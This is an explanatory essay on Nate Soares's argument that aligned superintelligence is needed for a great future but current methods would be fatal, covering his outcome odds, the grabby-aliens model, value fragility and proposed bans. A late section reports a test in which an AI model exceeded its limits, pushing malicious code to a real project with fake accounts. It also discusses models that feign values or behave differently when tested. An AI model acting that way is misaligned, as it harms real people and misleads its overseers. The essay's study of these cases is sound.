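# Nate Soares on why superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient

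## What Soares claims, and the odds he gives

On 31 October 2022, Nate Soares published the essay "Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient" on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where people discuss AI risk, and on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. He argues that humanity should eventually build AI far smarter than itself, because otherwise most of what the future could hold will be wasted. But he also argues that if humanity builds such an AI with anything like its present techniques and understanding, the AI will kill everyone and leave the reachable universe worthless.

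Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose stated mission is to address the most serious hazards of smarter-than-human AI. His Hachette Book Group author biography, *Nate Soares*, lists earlier work at Microsoft and Google. People outside the field mostly know Soares and MIRI for their warnings. He later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's research scientists predict an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

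Soares wrote the essay partly to stop readers concluding from this that these people never want superintelligence. "I'm pro-singularity," he writes, the singularity being the point at which machine intelligence transforms civilisation. He wants digital people to exist and to get the same respect as biological ones. He would like humanity to befriend aliens, and to have descendants whose goals would baffle him. He objects to the current approach to building superintelligence because he thinks it leads to none of this.

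Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, assembled the text from a shorter draft and conversations with Soares, and expanded it. Bensinger also supplied many of the categories, including a scale of good and bad futures, and asked Soares to put odds on them.

### The vocabulary

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best human thinking in practically every domain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason across domains as humans do. Soares expects the first AGIs to pass the human level quickly, with superintelligence following soon after.

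Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers would want on reflection. Soares splits it into two problems. The "easy" problem is to aim an AGI at one limited task, stopping the spread of other dangerous AGIs. The "hard" problem is to aim an AGI at anything at all, including open-ended goals that nobody knows how to write down. He does not think alignment is beyond human science. In an earlier post, quoted in the discussion below *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he called it "a normal problem of mastering some scientific field". He thinks the problem is trickier because humanity probably has to master general intelligence before it has had much practice with real AGIs, but this alone would not undermine his hope. His hope was undermined because nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts, and because he did not expect most people to see the need until too late.

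To define "what its makers would want on reflection", Soares uses an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). CEV is roughly what a group would want if its members knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were closer to the people they wish they were. Yudkowsky would count only the wishes that converge under these conditions, and would start from all humans, weighted equally. CEV describes a target, but nobody has a procedure for computing it.

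Soares calls the part of the universe that Earth-originating life could reach its "universe-shard". The shard ends where the expansion of space puts galaxies out of reach, or where it meets the defended borders of another advanced civilisation. When he talks about how well the future goes, he means how well someone uses everything in the shard.

### The ranking

Soares ranks four candidates who might end up deciding what happens to the shard. Humans with aligned superintelligence rank first, followed by humans who never get superintelligence, a randomly chosen alien species, and misaligned AI. He guesses that a large factor separates each from the next, though he finds the ratios very hard to estimate.

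Soares draws a practical lesson from each gap. Because humans without superintelligence would do drastically worse than humans with an aligned one, humanity should not permanently give up on building it. Because a random alien species would plausibly do drastically worse than humans left to themselves, people should not be indifferent to human extinction just because aliens would settle the galaxies instead. If the nearest aliens are 500 million light-years away, extinction would also leave a sphere of stars of about that radius unused. The same gap counts against trying to give an AI good values by imitating evolution, since success would at best produce something like an alien. And because misaligned AI would do drastically worse than the aliens, the alignment problem matters enormously.

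Soares is less confident in the comparison between aliens and humans than in the other two. He calls it merely plausible and much harder to predict.

### Seven bins and four scenarios

To pin Soares down, Bensinger asked him to spread his expectations over seven bins:

- Strong Utopia: the future realises at least 95% of its potential value.
- Weak Utopia: the future loses more than 5% of that value, but is at least as good as filling the shard with computronium (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible) and using it to run glorious, merely human civilisations, with more satisfying lives and far fewer pointless misfortunes.
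- Pretty Good: worse than that, but at least as good as a shard full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022.
- Conscious Meh: worse again, though no worse than an empty shard, and with a lot of conscious experience in it.
- Unconscious Meh: the same range of value, with little or no conscious experience.
- Weak Dystopia: worse than an empty shard.
- Strong Dystopia: about as bad as physics allows.

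The category names sound milder than the outcomes they cover. "Pretty Good" covers galaxies full of contented people, which would be extraordinarily good by everyday standards. "Unconscious Meh" includes a future in which an AI kills everyone and then fills space with "molecular squiggles", the essay's stand-in for worthless structures, because human extinction has no category of its own.

Soares gives odds for four scenarios, taking each scenario as given. In the best one, humanity has solved *all* the problems of aiming superintelligence at what humans would ideally want. In the scenario of unboosted humans, people never get advanced AI or radically enhance their own intelligence. Soares finds this so unrealistic that he imagines the world as a simulation whose operator keeps blocking the technology. Otherwise, he writes, he would have to assume a permanent dictatorship hostile to it. In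 the alien scenario, a random species that has solved its own alignment problem arrives tomorrow and takes over the shard. In the misaligned scenario, humans build and deploy a superintelligence that does not aim at what they would ideally want.

Soares gave his answers as odds. The table shows them with rounded percentages; "~0" stands for a probability above zero but below 0.5%.

| Outcome | Humans with aligned ASI | Unboosted humans | Random aliens | Misaligned AI |
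|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | nearly all | 1 (3%) | 1 (1%) | ~0 |
| Weak Utopia | ~0 | 5 (15%) | 1 (1%) | ~0 |
| Pretty Good | ~0 | 7 (21%) | 40 (43%) | ~0 |
| Conscious Meh | ~0 | 5 (15%) | 20 (22%) | 1 (10%) |
| Unconscious Meh | ~0 | 14 (42%) | 25 (27%) | 9 (90%) |
| Weak Dystopia | ~0 | 1 (3%) | 5 (5%) | ~0 |
| Strong Dystopia | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |

The odds for unboosted humans are gloomier than Soares's opinion of humans, because he expects aliens or alien-built AI to overrun them four times out of five. He gives aliens the highest odds of Weak Dystopia, since a species that cares about some of the same things as humans can also be cruel about them. He gives misaligned AI almost no chance of producing a dystopia because he expects it to leave behind close to nothing.

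These odds are all conditional. They describe how good the future would be if a given scenario came about, not how likely that scenario is, so the 90% in the last column is not a "probability of doom". Four years later, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported an estimate closer to that. Soares puts the chance that humanity does not have ten more years at better than even.

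### What the definitions settle in advance

One commenter objected that misaligned AI is bad by definition and aligned superintelligence is good by definition, so the question amounts to asking how likely a machine that produces good outcomes is to produce a good outcome. Bensinger accepted part of this. He expected most people to agree about the aligned scenario, and thought most of the remaining disagreement would come from how people interpreted words like "ideally", "good" and "problems". He would have been happy to skip the question, but kept it as a possible baseline for the others.

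Bensinger kept his position on misaligned AI because a huge range of outcomes fits the definition. On his reading, the makers failed to get the AI to do exactly what they wanted, and it took permanent control and did something else, which might be fairly close to their wishes or nowhere near. The definition excludes only outcomes that match those wishes exactly, even by chance. For example, if an alien wanted only as much computronium as possible, and built an AI that filled the universe with computronium because the AI valued calculating pi, Bensinger would call that AI aligned by accident. Someone who thinks AI will come out exactly right with no effort can therefore accept the last column and simply expect the first. But anyone who thinks near misses are likely, and still quite good, disagrees with the last column, because Soares gives such outcomes next to no weight.

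Bensinger, however, added the condition of permanent control. Under the essay's wording, a superintelligence with slightly wrong aims would count as misaligned even if people could still switch it off and correct it. A 90% chance of Unconscious Meh would be hard to defend in that case, so Soares must also assume that nobody will be able to correct the superintelligence.

Another commenter objected to the first column, which is supposedly trivial. The commenter roughly halved their odds of a good outcome because many groups might get aligned AI at about the same time and follow short-sighted incentives until competition ruins everyone. Whether this contradicts Soares depends on who "we" are in "what we'd ideally want". If "we" means humanity as a whole, ruinous competition would show that humanity had not solved all the problems. If each group has only aligned its own AI, the objection holds.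 Either way, the first column is not a reliable forecast for a world in which engineers have solved the technical problem but politics hasn't changed.

There is also no column for a small group that uses an obedient AI to seize power. One reader put substantial probability on this outcome, with a government leader or corporate board in charge, and with results ranging from a loss of 20 or 30% of the future's value to a value far below zero. The reply in the comments was that selfishness could not do that much damage, because satisfying the selfish wants of everyone now alive would take less than a hundredth of one galaxy, and a ruler would gain nothing by making the rest dismal. That reply addresses greed but does little to address a ruler who sincerely wants every future mind to live by one creed.

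A more technical complaint about the 95% line is that its meaning depends on whether value is bounded. Suppose value levels off once civilisation has filled a tenth of the reachable galaxies. Then humanity could waste half of them and still be in Strong Utopia. If value instead rises in proportion to the resources used, wasting 6% of the galaxies would rule out Strong Utopia. Soares doesn't say whether value is bounded, so two people could expect the same physical future and put it in different bins. *No Easy Eutopia*, a later essay on the same subject, defines a "near-best" future as one with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and a "mostly-great" future as one with at least 50%. It belongs to the series that MacAskill (2025) collected in *Better Futures*, which treats bounded and unbounded views of value separately.

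### Odds as a statement of belief

Some readers objected to having numbers at all, and one complained that figures like these are fiction. Soares had conceded much of this in advance. He calls the odds very rough, unstable and off-the-cuff, says no quantitative model lies behind them, and expects he would find some of them inconsistent if he thought for longer. He gives them because "likely" and "very unlikely" would be even less informative. The reply to the complaint was similar, that the numbers describe what somebody believes and do not measure anything.

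That seems right, and it means that the 90% adds no evidence to the arguments behind it. But stating a belief in numbers makes its errors easier to find. The top three bins, Pretty Good or better, add up to 46% for random aliens and 39% for unboosted humans. The humans are ahead only on the two utopias, 18% to 2%, so the ranking of those two columns depends on how much better a utopia is than a Pretty Good future. If both utopias are equally valuable and everything below Pretty Good is worth zero, the humans rank higher only when a utopia is worth more than about 1.4 times as much as a Pretty Good future.

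Soares would easily meet that threshold. He suspects, without much confidence, that giving the shard to aliens loses "orders of magnitude" of value compared with leaving it to cognitively limited humans who keep control of it. His odds limit the size of that loss. If the aliens have a 1% chance of Strong Utopia, then, ignoring dystopias, the expected value of giving them the shard cannot be much below a hundredth of the value of the best possible future.

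## Why he thinks superintelligence is needed, and why MIRI seeks a halt

Soares has two arguments against giving up superintelligence forever. The first is that humanity would need it for defence. He expects that other species, or AIs that those species built and lost control of, are expanding through space and would eventually reach humanity. If humanity had refused to build anything smarter than itself, he puts the odds that they would overpower it at 4:1. The second is that, even if nobody ever came, people with today's brains would find only a small part of what a good future could contain. Soares expects the best futures to look strange and to involve new kinds of minds, and he doubts that unaided humans would think of most of what is worth doing, let alone manage to do it.

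### Why expect aliens at all

The 4:1 odds need explaining because nobody has ever detected an alien. Soares's reasoning draws heavily on the economist Robin Hanson, who starts from the observation that humans seem to have appeared very early in cosmic history.

Hanson assumes that a planet must complete several very unlikely steps before it produces a civilisation. With *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all by time *t* grows roughly as *t* to the power *n*. If there are six steps, a planet that stays habitable a hundred times as long as Earth has 100⁶, or a trillion, times Earth's chance of producing a civilisation. Small, dim stars burn for trillions of years. If their planets can support life, nearly all civilisations should appear in the far future, yet humans appeared less than 14 billion years after the Big Bang.

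Hanson's explanation is that civilisations face a deadline for arising. He supposes that some civilisations, which he calls "grabby aliens", expand fast, visibly change whatever they reach, and keep going until they meet each other. Once they have taken all the space, no new civilisation can arise there. Any civilisation must therefore arise before the space runs out, and relative to that deadline humans aren't early.

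The same model suggests that the aliens are far away. If they had started nearby, they would have taken Earth before humans evolved. If they started far away and travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, they arrive not long after the first light from their expansion, so people should see an empty sky for most of the time before they come. This is one answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in a universe with so many planets.

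The argument that aliens would arrive is clever, but it relies on a single example of a civilisation and a guess about red dwarf planets. If those planets can't support complex life, most of the very long-lived sites for it are ruled out, and humans no longer look so early. Soares also needs the claim that the aliens would win, which this argument doesn't establish.

A commenter called Amelia challenged that claim. She argued that humans would have hundreds of millions of years to prepare, which is plenty of time to reach the limits of technology without AI. If physics limits how good weapons and defences can get, a civilisation that has reached the limit need not fear one that reached it sooner.

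The terms of Soares's scenario weaken this objection. His unboosted humans never get advanced AI or enhancement, no matter how much time they have. Humans who had reached the limits of technology could have both, so something must be holding them back, and it would probably hold back their defences too. But Amelia's point is still a reason to doubt odds as high as 4:1, because defenders don't have to be cleverer than an attacker if defence takes few enough resources. If humanity could hold even part of its territory, it would keep that part of the future.

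The problem Soares has in mind requires only one expanding species or machine within reach to survive, so it could arise even if most aliens destroyed themselves before they got here. Some surely would, and wars and plagues would reduce the number of arrivals. But a species that dies because it lost control of a superintelligence leaves the superintelligence behind, and Soares expects it to expand in its makers' place.

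### The sum behind the odds for unboosted humans

Soares's odds for unboosted humans, 1:5:7:5:14:1 from Strong Utopia down to Weak Dystopia, are a weighted average of three cases. He weights aliens taking over at 0.5, a misaligned AI taking over at 0.3, and humans keeping control at 0.2. He reuses his odds for random aliens and misaligned AI in the first two cases, and uses 10:50:2:5:5:1 for humans who keep control.

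The odds have to become percentages before anyone can add them, because each set has a different total. For example, the odds for humans in control add up to 73, so Strong Utopia gets 10/73, or 13.7%. A weight of 0.2 turns that into 2.7 percentage points. Here is the whole sum, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Aliens take over | Misaligned AI takes over | Humans keep control | Total | Soares's stated odds |
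|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 0.5 | 0 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Weak Utopia | 0.5 | 0 | 13.7 | 14.2 | 15.2 |
| Pretty Good | 21.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 22.3 | 21.2 |
| Conscious Meh | 10.9 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unconscious Meh | 13.6 | 27.0 | 1.4 | 42.0 | 42.4 |
| Weak Dystopia | 2.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The numbers match closely, allowing for rounding. Nearly all the chance of a utopia comes from the one case in five where humans keep control, and nearly all the "Pretty Good" futures come from aliens.

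The weights imply 5-to-3 odds that the conquerors are aliens who kept control of their AI rather than an AI that escaped its makers. That is surprisingly generous, since Soares expects humanity to fail at the same task. Perhaps he thinks humanity is unusually careless, or that species that survive long enough to expand tend to be careful. If the weights were 0.1 for aliens and 0.7 for misaligned AI, the chance of a Pretty Good future would drop from 22% to about 5%, while the chance of a utopia would hardly change.

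The 4:1 odds of a takeover matter far more. If those odds were even, with the same split between aliens and AI, the chance of a utopia would rise from about 18% to about 42%.

### How necessary is "necessary"?

If no aliens come, Soares gives humans who keep control an 82% chance of Weak Utopia or better without superintelligence. Most people would call even the least good version of Weak Utopia, a universe full of glorious human civilisations, an amazing future. So superintelligence isn't necessary for a future that is amazing in the ordinary sense, unless the aliens are real and dangerous.

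Soares can reply that Weak Utopia still wastes most of what was possible. He gives unaided humans only a 14% chance of Strong Utopia, but thinks humans with aligned superintelligence are almost sure to reach it. How much this matters depends on how much better the best futures are than the minimum for Weak Utopia. He gives no figure for this, so the table below uses three possible ones. It scores Strong Utopia as 100 and everything worse than Weak Utopia as zero, which somewhat undervalues the Pretty Good futures.

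| If Weak Utopia is worth | Humans who keep control get | Unboosted humans, aliens included, get |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 75 | 17 |
| 50 | 48 | 11 |
| 1 | 14 | 3 |

Humans with aligned superintelligence would get close to 100 in every row. So by giving up superintelligence, an undisturbed humanity would lose about a quarter of the future's value if Weak Utopia is nearly as good as the best future, and about six-sevenths if Weak Utopia is worth next to nothing by comparison. The loss can't be much larger than that, because unaided humans have a 14% chance of reaching Strong Utopia anyway. Aliens make the loss severe in every row.

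The comparison also leaves out an important alternative, human enhancement. A civilisation of greatly enhanced people, some perhaps running on computers, might defend itself and explore strange new ways of living without building an AI from scratch. Soares's odds support the claim that humanity needs much more intelligence than it has now, but they don't establish that this intelligence must be artificial. His own later proposals make use of the possibility that it needn't be.

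### From an early AGI to an international halt

Yudkowsky and two co-founders started MIRI in 2000 to develop smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

In the 2022 essay, Soares favoured delay. He saw no plausible path to a permanent ban, so he had little reason to fear that a delay would become permanent. But he hoped the delay would end with an early AGI aligned well enough to stop more dangerous ones from spreading.

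MIRI then lost most of its hope in that plan. In November 2023 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took part in a US Senate forum on AI. In *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) still described MIRI as a nonprofit that studies the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. Weeks later, in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI would now try to get the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

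Bourgon wrote that MIRI made the change because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. He wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. If governments wouldn't agree to a halt yet, he wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field later.

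Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the new priorities. A note by Thiergart in the same update said that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that technical evidence would persuade regulators and laboratories better than philosophical argument. A commenter questioned the pessimism about alignment, estimating that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever attacked the problem directly with original ideas, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. The commenter compared this to physicists' search for the ether, which lasted decades until Einstein dropped the assumption behind it and progress came quickly. A defender of MIRI's strategy conceded in reply that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that alignment won't be solved in time.

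The case for a halt depends on that premise, much as the case for superintelligence depends on his argument about aliens. Someone who thinks a breakthrough is likely within a few years can accept everything in the 2022 essay about the value of the future and still oppose MIRI's policy.

### What would have to change before building resumes

Bourgon said that humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, would have to change drastically before the halt could end. People would also have to be able to secure the systems against malicious or careless users. Citing Soares's essay, he added that MIRI would consider it an "enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence.

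Neither condition comes with a test, and Bourgon admitted that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to go on. To get around this, Soares proposes that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and instead work on enhancing human thinking or on whole-brain emulation, which means copying a human brain onto a computer in enough detail that the copy works as a mind. Bourgon thought this approach had far lower risks and much clearer signs of success. It is easier to check whether a person has become better at mathematics than whether a machine with an alien mind can be trusted. He also thought the approach could bring many of the near-term benefits of aligned AGI, including a lower risk of extinction.

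Soares and Yudkowsky go further than MIRI as a whole in thinking that humans shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their present level of ability, and should leave it to smarter successors. Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* gives the more usual reason for a pause, to let work on safety and governance catch up with AI's capabilities. On Soares's view, giving the same researchers more time might not be enough.

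His version therefore needs a longer halt. In an autumn 2023 poll answered by most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. A child born that autumn with greatly enhanced intelligence would still be in primary school by then. Nobody knows how long brain emulation would take. Without a halt, enhancement would almost certainly come too late.

Soares and Yudkowsky made the case for a halt to a wide audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*, Soares argued that current AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control because developers grow them instead of crafting them. He called for an international ban on research toward superintelligence. By then, stopping all developers, including careful ones, had replaced the 2022 goal of an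 early aligned AGI.

### A ban with no stated end

In September 2026, a US senator and a congressman proposed a bill that sounds very similar. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced it in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would "permanently ban" the development and deployment of superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI in the meantime.

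In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar would end the pause once a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules for safe development, but they give no such condition for ending the ban. The agency would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built anyway, and offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Congress can repeal laws, so "permanent" can only mean that the ban has no built-in end. MIRI wants a halt that lasts until people know enough, while Sanders and Casar don't name anything people could learn that would lift their ban.

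A few months earlier, Sanders had handled this differently in another bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Its moratorium on new AI data centres would last until Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to a clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. That clause leaves the decision to politicians, but it at least provides for the moratorium to end. The bill's findings also quote a public call for a ban on superintelligence that included conditions for lifting the ban.

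The September bill also sets a lower threshold for a ban than Soares does. Sanders and Casar would ban any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the ban extends to "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. Del Schlangen objected in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that AI already in use has these traits by the sponsors' own account. If so, the bill would cover existing systems as well as future ones.

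Neither the announcement nor the summary mentions MIRI. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported support from employees of AI companies, some of whom sound rather like Soares. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, backed a ban as a good change "for the foreseeable future". Neither was asking humanity to give up superintelligence permanently.

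MIRI also wants an international halt, whereas this bill would start with the United States and direct the government to seek agreements with other countries. On Soares's argument, the order matters because a misaligned superintelligence built abroad would kill Americans as surely as one built in California. A national ban therefore helps only if it slows the leading developers or persuades other governments to negotiate. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, had objected to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement.

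### What delay costs people now alive

Critics of a ban point to the benefits people would miss. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said in ITIF (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. Casar answered that the bill would leave many AI systems alone and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs too. His answer covers the medicine that today's kinds of AI can deliver, but not a cure for ageing if finding one takes a superintelligence.

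The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the more serious version of this objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", since everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

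A simple example shows how he could reach this view. Suppose someone has 40 years left to live, but would have 1,000 with an aligned superintelligence. If the only options are to build superintelligence now or never, and the person only wants to maximise their expected years of life, they should accept up to a 96% chance that it kills them immediately.

But MIRI is proposing to wait, which is a different choice. Roughly 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so about 15% of the people alive at the start of a 20-year halt would die during it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 95% now and the halt reduces it to 50%. Building now would save 5% of people on average, while waiting would save about 42%. If the chance is only 10% and the halt halves it, building now would save 90% and waiting about 81%. Even for someone who cares only about people now alive, the better choice depends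 mostly on how dangerous superintelligence is today and how much safer a halt would make it. Bostrom's models include safety progress of this kind, and under many assumptions he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

The halt might also never end. Regulators with no clear test for safety could keep extending it, and a generation that grew up under a ban might see no reason to lift it. In the pessimistic example, waiting is still better for people now alive unless the chance of a permanent halt is above about 88%. For someone who puts the danger at 30% now and 5% after 20 years, a 14% chance of permanence is enough to make waiting worse. Because Soares thinks the technology is so dangerous, he has much less reason to worry about permanence than most people do. MIRI responds to the risk by saying openly that the halt should end and by proposing human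 enhancement as a way to make that possible.

In the forum post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he had also planned to analyse the timing from an impersonal perspective, which counts the whole future, but had left that for later work. From that perspective, a long delay would lose very little. If the galaxies stay usable for billions of years, waiting a century uses less than a ten-millionth of that time. A permanent halt would lose far more, because by Soares's own odds it would leave humanity with about a 3% chance of Strong Utopia.

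## Why misaligned AI is expected to lose nearly all value

Soares can accept the losses from a long halt because he thinks building superintelligence now would lose far more. He gives a misaligned superintelligence almost no chance of producing even a Pretty Good future. He doesn't expect a milder result, such as a civilisation with odd priorities, even from an AI that learned most of what humans care about and got a few things wrong. He argues that what humans would want on reflection has many separate parts, and that an AI that picks up only some of them has no reason to preserve the rest. He also argues that nobody knows how to train an AI that reliably has them all.

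### One missing value

The original version of the argument is Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which imagines a mind with nearly all human values but missing one. If it lacked the human dislike of repetition, it might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. If it didn't care whether its feelings were about something real, it might enjoy the sense of having made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. If it didn't value conscious experience, it might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky wasn't sure this last case was possible, because consciousness still confused him. He claimed that more than one such loss would be enough on its own to make the future worthless, but not that every one would.

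Yudkowsky argues that a capable agent doesn't need human-like boredom, in reply to the objection that an agent that never tries anything new gets stuck. An agent that explores only to find the best option stops searching once it expects to gain more by using the best one it has found, and then repeats that option. Humans want some novelty for its own sake. On his account, evolution turned a strategy that helped our ancestors reproduce into a feeling that no longer depends on being useful.

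The main evidence that human values have many parts is that they seem to. *Complexity of value*, a LessWrong reference article, starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for themselves, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. These don't appear to reduce to one another, and most have no short definition that a programmer could write down. But the article concedes that settling the matter requires first settling what makes anything valuable. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasant experience matters, would say the list has one item and that endlessly repeating one perfect moment is fine. Hedonists would still have reason to worry, though, because an AI that isn't aiming at pleasure has no more reason to produce it than to produce friendship.

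In his 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems Are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, Yudkowsky concluded that AI builders should look for ways to make a machine learn human values in detail, instead of giving it the kind of simple goal that people tend to propose when they first hear of the problem. A shorter version of the paper appeared as *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*.

### Why the rest would not survive

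An AI that places no value on friends could get rid of friendship without hating it, because it could use the matter and energy that friends need for something it does value. Whether a slight kindness towards humans would stop it is a separate dispute, but an AI without any such kindness would have no reason to spare them.

This reasoning assumes that the AI is a determined optimiser. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that advanced AI has to be one. She points out that a system can reliably tidy a house or run a company's social media without searching for every possible way to further its goals. Its goals might also concern only the near future. For example, someone whose main concern is winning a timed chess game doesn't stop to save money that could help them play better.

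These are good reasons to think that many AIs would never try to take over. They are weaker reasons to improve the odds in Soares's last column, which apply only if a superintelligence has already taken permanent control. An AI with modest or short-term aims probably wouldn't have done that.

### How close is close enough?

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) argues that this would lead to a galaxy tiled with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a very good recogniser of human expressions. But happy people and smile shapes always appear together in the training data, so the data alone can't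 determine which the machine ends up valuing.

Early testing might not catch the mistake either. In his contribution to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015), Yudkowsky imagines such an AI making people smile, which looks like success. It finds a more efficient way to get smiles only later, when it can manufacture things at the molecular scale.

Grace thinks this worry applies to an older kind of AI. She compares leaving boredom out of human values to leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory or a person trying to write down all their values might make such an omission, but a machine that learns from many examples hardly ever does. She looked at a website of computer-generated faces and found almost none badly misshapen. She writes that if AI learns her values as well as it learned faces, it might carry them out better than she does.

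She also doubts that an AI's values need to match human values exactly. Humans disagree with one another, probably even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. So an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, on average, than putting some other human in charge. She can't think of a slight difference in values that would be a disaster, and she doubts, for example, that an AI would ruin the universe by caring a little too much about satisfaction compared with joy.

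Grace is right that small errors in an AI's values are harmless *if they are small everywhere*. Suppose every possible future has a score from 0 to 100 under human values, and the AI's scores are never off by more than 1 point. The AI builds the future it scores highest. It can have overrated that future by at most 1 point and underrated the best one by at most 1 point, so humanity loses at most 2 points.

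Making an AI's judgement accurate everywhere is hard, because training checks it only on situations that people can collect or invent, while a superintelligence could choose among futures unlike any of them. If an AI scored every future perfectly except for one bizarre future that it wildly overrated, it would build that one. The website's faces wouldn't reveal this kind of error, because the software produces typical faces. When researchers search instead for the image that a classifier rates most highly, the result is often unrecognisable to people.

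Grace admits that another danger could make the gap arbitrarily large. Training might produce an AI that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to pursue its own. More examples wouldn't fix this, since such an AI would get them all right.

### What a model judged and what it did

Recent tests offer some evidence about whether AI models act on the values they appear to have learned. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of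 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst run. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that this had done no real-world harm.

The researchers then rebuilt the test as a simulation to find out why. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though Mythos 5 was an especially clear case.

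This is a problem for Grace's comparison with faces. Mythos 5 had learned to recognise harm well enough to answer questions correctly, but it still attacked. Her argument requires AI both to learn what people value and to act on it, and good answers are evidence only of the learning.

The result doesn't show much more than that. Mythos 5 was pursuing the goal its testers had set, not an alien goal of its own, and it stayed within the limits in 34 of the 43 runs. Such failures also seem rare outside this test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet and misbehaved. The search did not cover AISI's test. It found four break-ins to real outside systems, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

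Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI repeated the test, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. This problem would be worse with a superintelligence. Tests can show that current training leaves a gap between a model's judgments and its actions, but no test can put a model in a position to remake the universe with nobody able to stop it.

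### Why aliens might do better

Soares ranks random aliens above misaligned AI because natural selection shaped them, as it shaped humans. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would be worst. He adds that if aliens had independently evolved just these three, humans might want to be friends with them. Aliens could plausibly evolve sympathy, because a species that builds a civilisation has probably had to cooperate, and perhaps to raise its young. Among humans, such pressures seem to have produced real concern for others.

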